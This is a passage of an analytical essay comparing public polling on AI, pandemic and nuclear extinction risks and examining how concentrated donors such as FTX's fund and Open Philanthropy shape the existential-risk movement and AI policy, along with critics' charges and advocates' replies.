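In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. When YouGov asked a similar question in 2023, about 17% chose AI.

Public concern is more even. In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 53% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that a pandemic would cause human extinction and 46% that AI would, compared with 25% for an alien invasion.

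The public ranks these dangers in nearly the reverse order of Ord, who puts AI first and nuclear war far below engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* explains that its priorities differ from the public's partly because it gives weight to neglectedness. Neglectedness is a good reason to work on a danger that others consider less likely, but it doesn't explain why people disagree about which danger is more likely to kill everyone. People may be calling a war that kills billions "extinction", even if some would survive. 80,000 Hours also wonders whether people know that engineered pandemics could be much worse than natural ones.

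Questions about AI alone produce very different results depending on the wording and on who answers.

| Date | Who answered | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 70% |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | The same | About 40% |
| March 2026 | 89 people attending a talk on AI extinction, before it began | The same | 93% |
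| June 2026 | 3,008 registered American voters | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| June 2026 | The same voters | AI is one of their two most important issues | 6% |
| September 2026 | Americans | Concerned about AI as a threat to human survival | 73% |

The first three surveys used the exact wording of the 2023 statement on extinction risk. YouGov conducted the national poll for the AI Policy Institute, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The 70% agreement in that poll does not necessarily show support for putting AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, though people often read it that way. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times more important than AI could still agree that both should be global priorities. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster offers no alternative.

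In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree than those who had not. Learning about AI may make people more worried, or worried students may choose to study it.

The 2026 figure comes from a public event at Harvard, where Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the audience's answers before and after the event, which included a short talk, a longer discussion that covered objections, and time for questions. Agreement with the statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The median estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

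These figures are not a reliable measure of public opinion. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, only about half of those present completed both surveys, and the speaker was one of the researchers. The changes in people's estimates are more informative than the estimates themselves. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. So an hour-long talk can raise newcomers' estimates, at least on the day, but it may do little to persuade people who already know the arguments.

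Public concern about AI was high by autumn 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, though Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported similar results two weeks earlier. Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (2026) describes another survey, in which fear of AI ranked above fear of a loved one dying.

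Very few people treat AI as a political priority, however. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but 25% of all voters thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. Only the remaining 2%, about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, ranked AI in their top two. The title is probably unfair to say the rest don't care, since a voter may care a great deal about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. But a legislator who thinks about re-election will notice which issues voters put first, as the supporters of the pandemic plan discovered.

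Concern about nuclear war can also rise and fall with the news. In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, 71% of Americans thought the invasion had made the use of nuclear weapons somewhere in the world more likely. By February 2026, only 49% thought the war had done so, according to AP-NORC (2026). Four years of fighting without a nuclear attack would be enough to make many people less afraid, so the drop need not be due to the large growth in attention to AI over the same period.

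### When several causes depend on one donor

Causes that share one donor's money certainly crowd each other out, and a sudden loss can affect several of them at once. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which Bliss puts at $29 billion at its height, was supposed to pay for work on all three dangers. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The team running its charitable Future Fund had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

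Pandemic, nuclear and AI organisations deal with different dangers and different parts of government, but all three fields lost money in the same week when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt after misusing its customers' deposits. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its main backer, and Longview Philanthropy lost most of the money it had expected to give for nuclear work. FTX's bankruptcy managers later investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received from the company.

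A portfolio of causes can be less diversified than it looks if the groups working on them share a donor. Suppose that one group works on AI, one on pandemics and one on nuclear war, that each depends on a single donor, and that any donor has a 10% chance of disappearing in a given year. The chance that all three groups lose their funding in the same year is 10% if they share a donor, but 0.1% if their donors are independent. The average number of groups that lose funding is the same in both cases, but with separate donors the surviving groups can usually hire some of the staff and continue some of the work. An AI group with ten unrelated donors may therefore be more financially secure than a broad organisation with one.

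The scandal also hurt the reputations of groups that had never taken money from FTX. According to Bliss, criticism of the existential-risk movement grew after the collapse, and many journalists and academics ridiculed the whole subject as a billionaire's fantasy or a way to improve his image. Having separate donors would therefore have protected the groups' budgets more than their reputations.

A donor can also reshape several fields by changing its priorities. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began by looking at a wide range of dangers. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) listed separate investigations of seven, including nuclear weapons, asteroids, volcanoes and biosecurity. AI was not one of the seven, though the report mentioned intelligent machines as a conceivable threat. At the time, only a few small organisations worked on catastrophic risks in general, with combined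 budgets of a few million dollars a year. Open Philanthropy had no strong view on whether donors should fund work on individual dangers or on all of them together.

Open Philanthropy later chose AI and biosecurity as its two main catastrophic risks, with smaller programmes on forecasting and on training people for the field. It did not set up a programme on nuclear weapons, which was a reasonable choice for one foundation given Ord's estimates and the existence of older nuclear funders. But after MacArthur left nuclear funding and FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor in the movement, raised its standard for new grants and kept to its chosen fields, so it did not fill the gap.

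Donors' decisions also influence what people study. A graduate student who could work on either arms control or AI safety will notice which field has fellowships and jobs. Ten years later, legislators looking for advice will find more experts on AI, and the number of people who now share the donor's original judgement may seem to confirm it. Donors who want to avoid this could pay outsiders to challenge their priorities, or keep funding a small programme in a field they consider less important so that its expertise survives.

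Relying on a few donors has some advantages. A large foundation can support an unpopular subject for a decade, as Open Philanthropy did with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security before COVID-19, and it can act without persuading thousands of members. Small donations tend to go to already familiar causes. The disadvantages matter more once the groups begin to lobby, because the public then has a reason to ask who is paying them and why.

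### The charge that a small network steers policy

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told him that the network was directing legislators towards speculative dangers and away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They also feared that it would promote licensing rules that favoured leading AI companies. Horizon denied that its fellowships promoted particular policies.

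Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year that it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

None of this shows that the advice was bad. Congressional offices have few technical staff, and outside organisations have placed scientists in them since the 1970s. Biden's order also required screening of synthetic DNA for federally funded research, which biosecurity specialists had recommended long before the AI boom. But an official who takes advice on licensing from a fellow should know if the fellow's salary comes from a foundation with ties to companies that might benefit from it.

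Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had made a deeper criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that an influential part of existential-risk research depends on moral views few people share, such as the belief that it would be a catastrophe if humanity survived but never achieved advanced technology. They also thought a small, unrepresentative group should not decide which risks humanity takes or what it gives up to avoid them. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding. If that fear was common, the movement's dependence on a few donors may also have made it harder for insiders to correct its mistakes.

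Bliss asked advocates how they thought about representing people who do not yet exist and cannot object. One called the answer "internal accountability", meaning that advocates must rely on the quality of their own moral reasoning because they get no feedback from future generations. Another thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, who tend to ignore unlikely dangers. Most also felt accountable to living people, and some compared the cost of each event with the number of children's lives the same money could save.

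An advocate who answers mainly to future people can always claim their support, and nobody can check the claim. The claim that future people would want to exist is easier to test than the claim that they would want a particular licensing law, but neither gives an advocate a mandate. Several of the people Bliss interviewed saw this problem and denied that they "represent" future generations.

The movement's members also differ from the population they hope to protect. In a 2020 survey that Bliss cites, 70.5% of respondents from the effective altruism community were men, 75.9% were white, and the median age was 27. Some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk because the proposals distracted from urgent problems at home and came from rich countries the diplomats did not trust. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly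 objects that wealthy groups talk about future suffering while remaining "ignorant of actual suffering".

These ideas may appeal to people outside Oxford and California. A member of the Legal Priorities Project ran an eleven-week course on them for about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some at first found the focus on the distant future "almost ridiculous", but by the end the group rated people in the far future as the most deserving of concern. The evidence is weak, since the teacher supported the cause and reported the results.

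Bliss thinks much of the press criticism is based on a shallow and inaccurate picture of the movement. That judgement deserves some weight because Bliss observed 59 meetings of the Legal Priorities Project over five months. But Bliss also acknowledges becoming an active participant in the movement's discussions, and so is not a neutral judge of whether its critics are fair.

### Replies to the charge

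The advocates' best-known reply is that the AI industry has far more money and access. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects including AI. In 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In Britain, AI companies and their allies have met ministers far more often than ControlAI has.

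This is a good answer to the claim that existential-risk donors dominate AI policy, but a less convincing defence of the donors' own methods, because opposing a wealthier interest does not make them accountable to the public. The two sides also overlap, since company heads signed the 2023 extinction statement. Whether the advocates are helping industry depends on the policy. A costly licensing system could protect large developers from smaller rivals, but a ban on superintelligence would probably not help a company that hopes to build it.

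Supporters also dispute the claim that extinction warnings are a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks that argument into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction led to hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests that, more simply, ChatGPT led to more investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract from current harms, as could warnings that concern only imaginary future systems and explicitly play down present problems.

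The advocates can cite polls to show that concern about AI extends beyond a few donors, since 73% of Americans are concerned about it as a threat to human survival. But people who are concerned about a danger don't necessarily support a particular law. Only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues, so the advocates can't claim that voters have asked them to put it first.

### Whether a broad agenda would help

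The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* report in which critics accused people worried about AI of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". An organisation that also works on pandemics and nuclear war is not open to that criticism. It can also point to dangers that are not speculative, since COVID-19 killed millions of people and two cities have suffered nuclear attacks.

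Covering all three dangers does much less to answer the complaint about who chooses. Guarding Against Pandemics worked on a real and recent danger, yet people still suspected its billionaire backer of using it to gain political influence for cryptocurrency. When Cremer and Kemp criticized the field in 2021, it already studied pandemics, nuclear war and AI together. A foundation that divides its money among three dangers still decides the shares in private, and a broader agenda gives it influence over more parts of government.

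Having several independent funders would help a broad group, but it would also help a group focused on AI. Either could publish its donors, disclose those donors' investments, and let people outside the movement review its priorities. Either could also find allies with their own reasons to care, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative did with casinos and veterans in Nevada. Those allies could leave if the campaign stopped serving them, so they would have more control over it than future generations do.

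Bliss mentions a proposal for citizens' panels with an explicit duty to consider future generations. A government could give such a panel evidence on AI, pandemics and nuclear war and ask its members how they would divide a fixed budget. Polls rarely ask people to make that choice. The members would depend on experts for estimates of the risks, so the organisers would have to include people who disagree about them. Elected politicians would still have to decide whether to follow the panel's advice.
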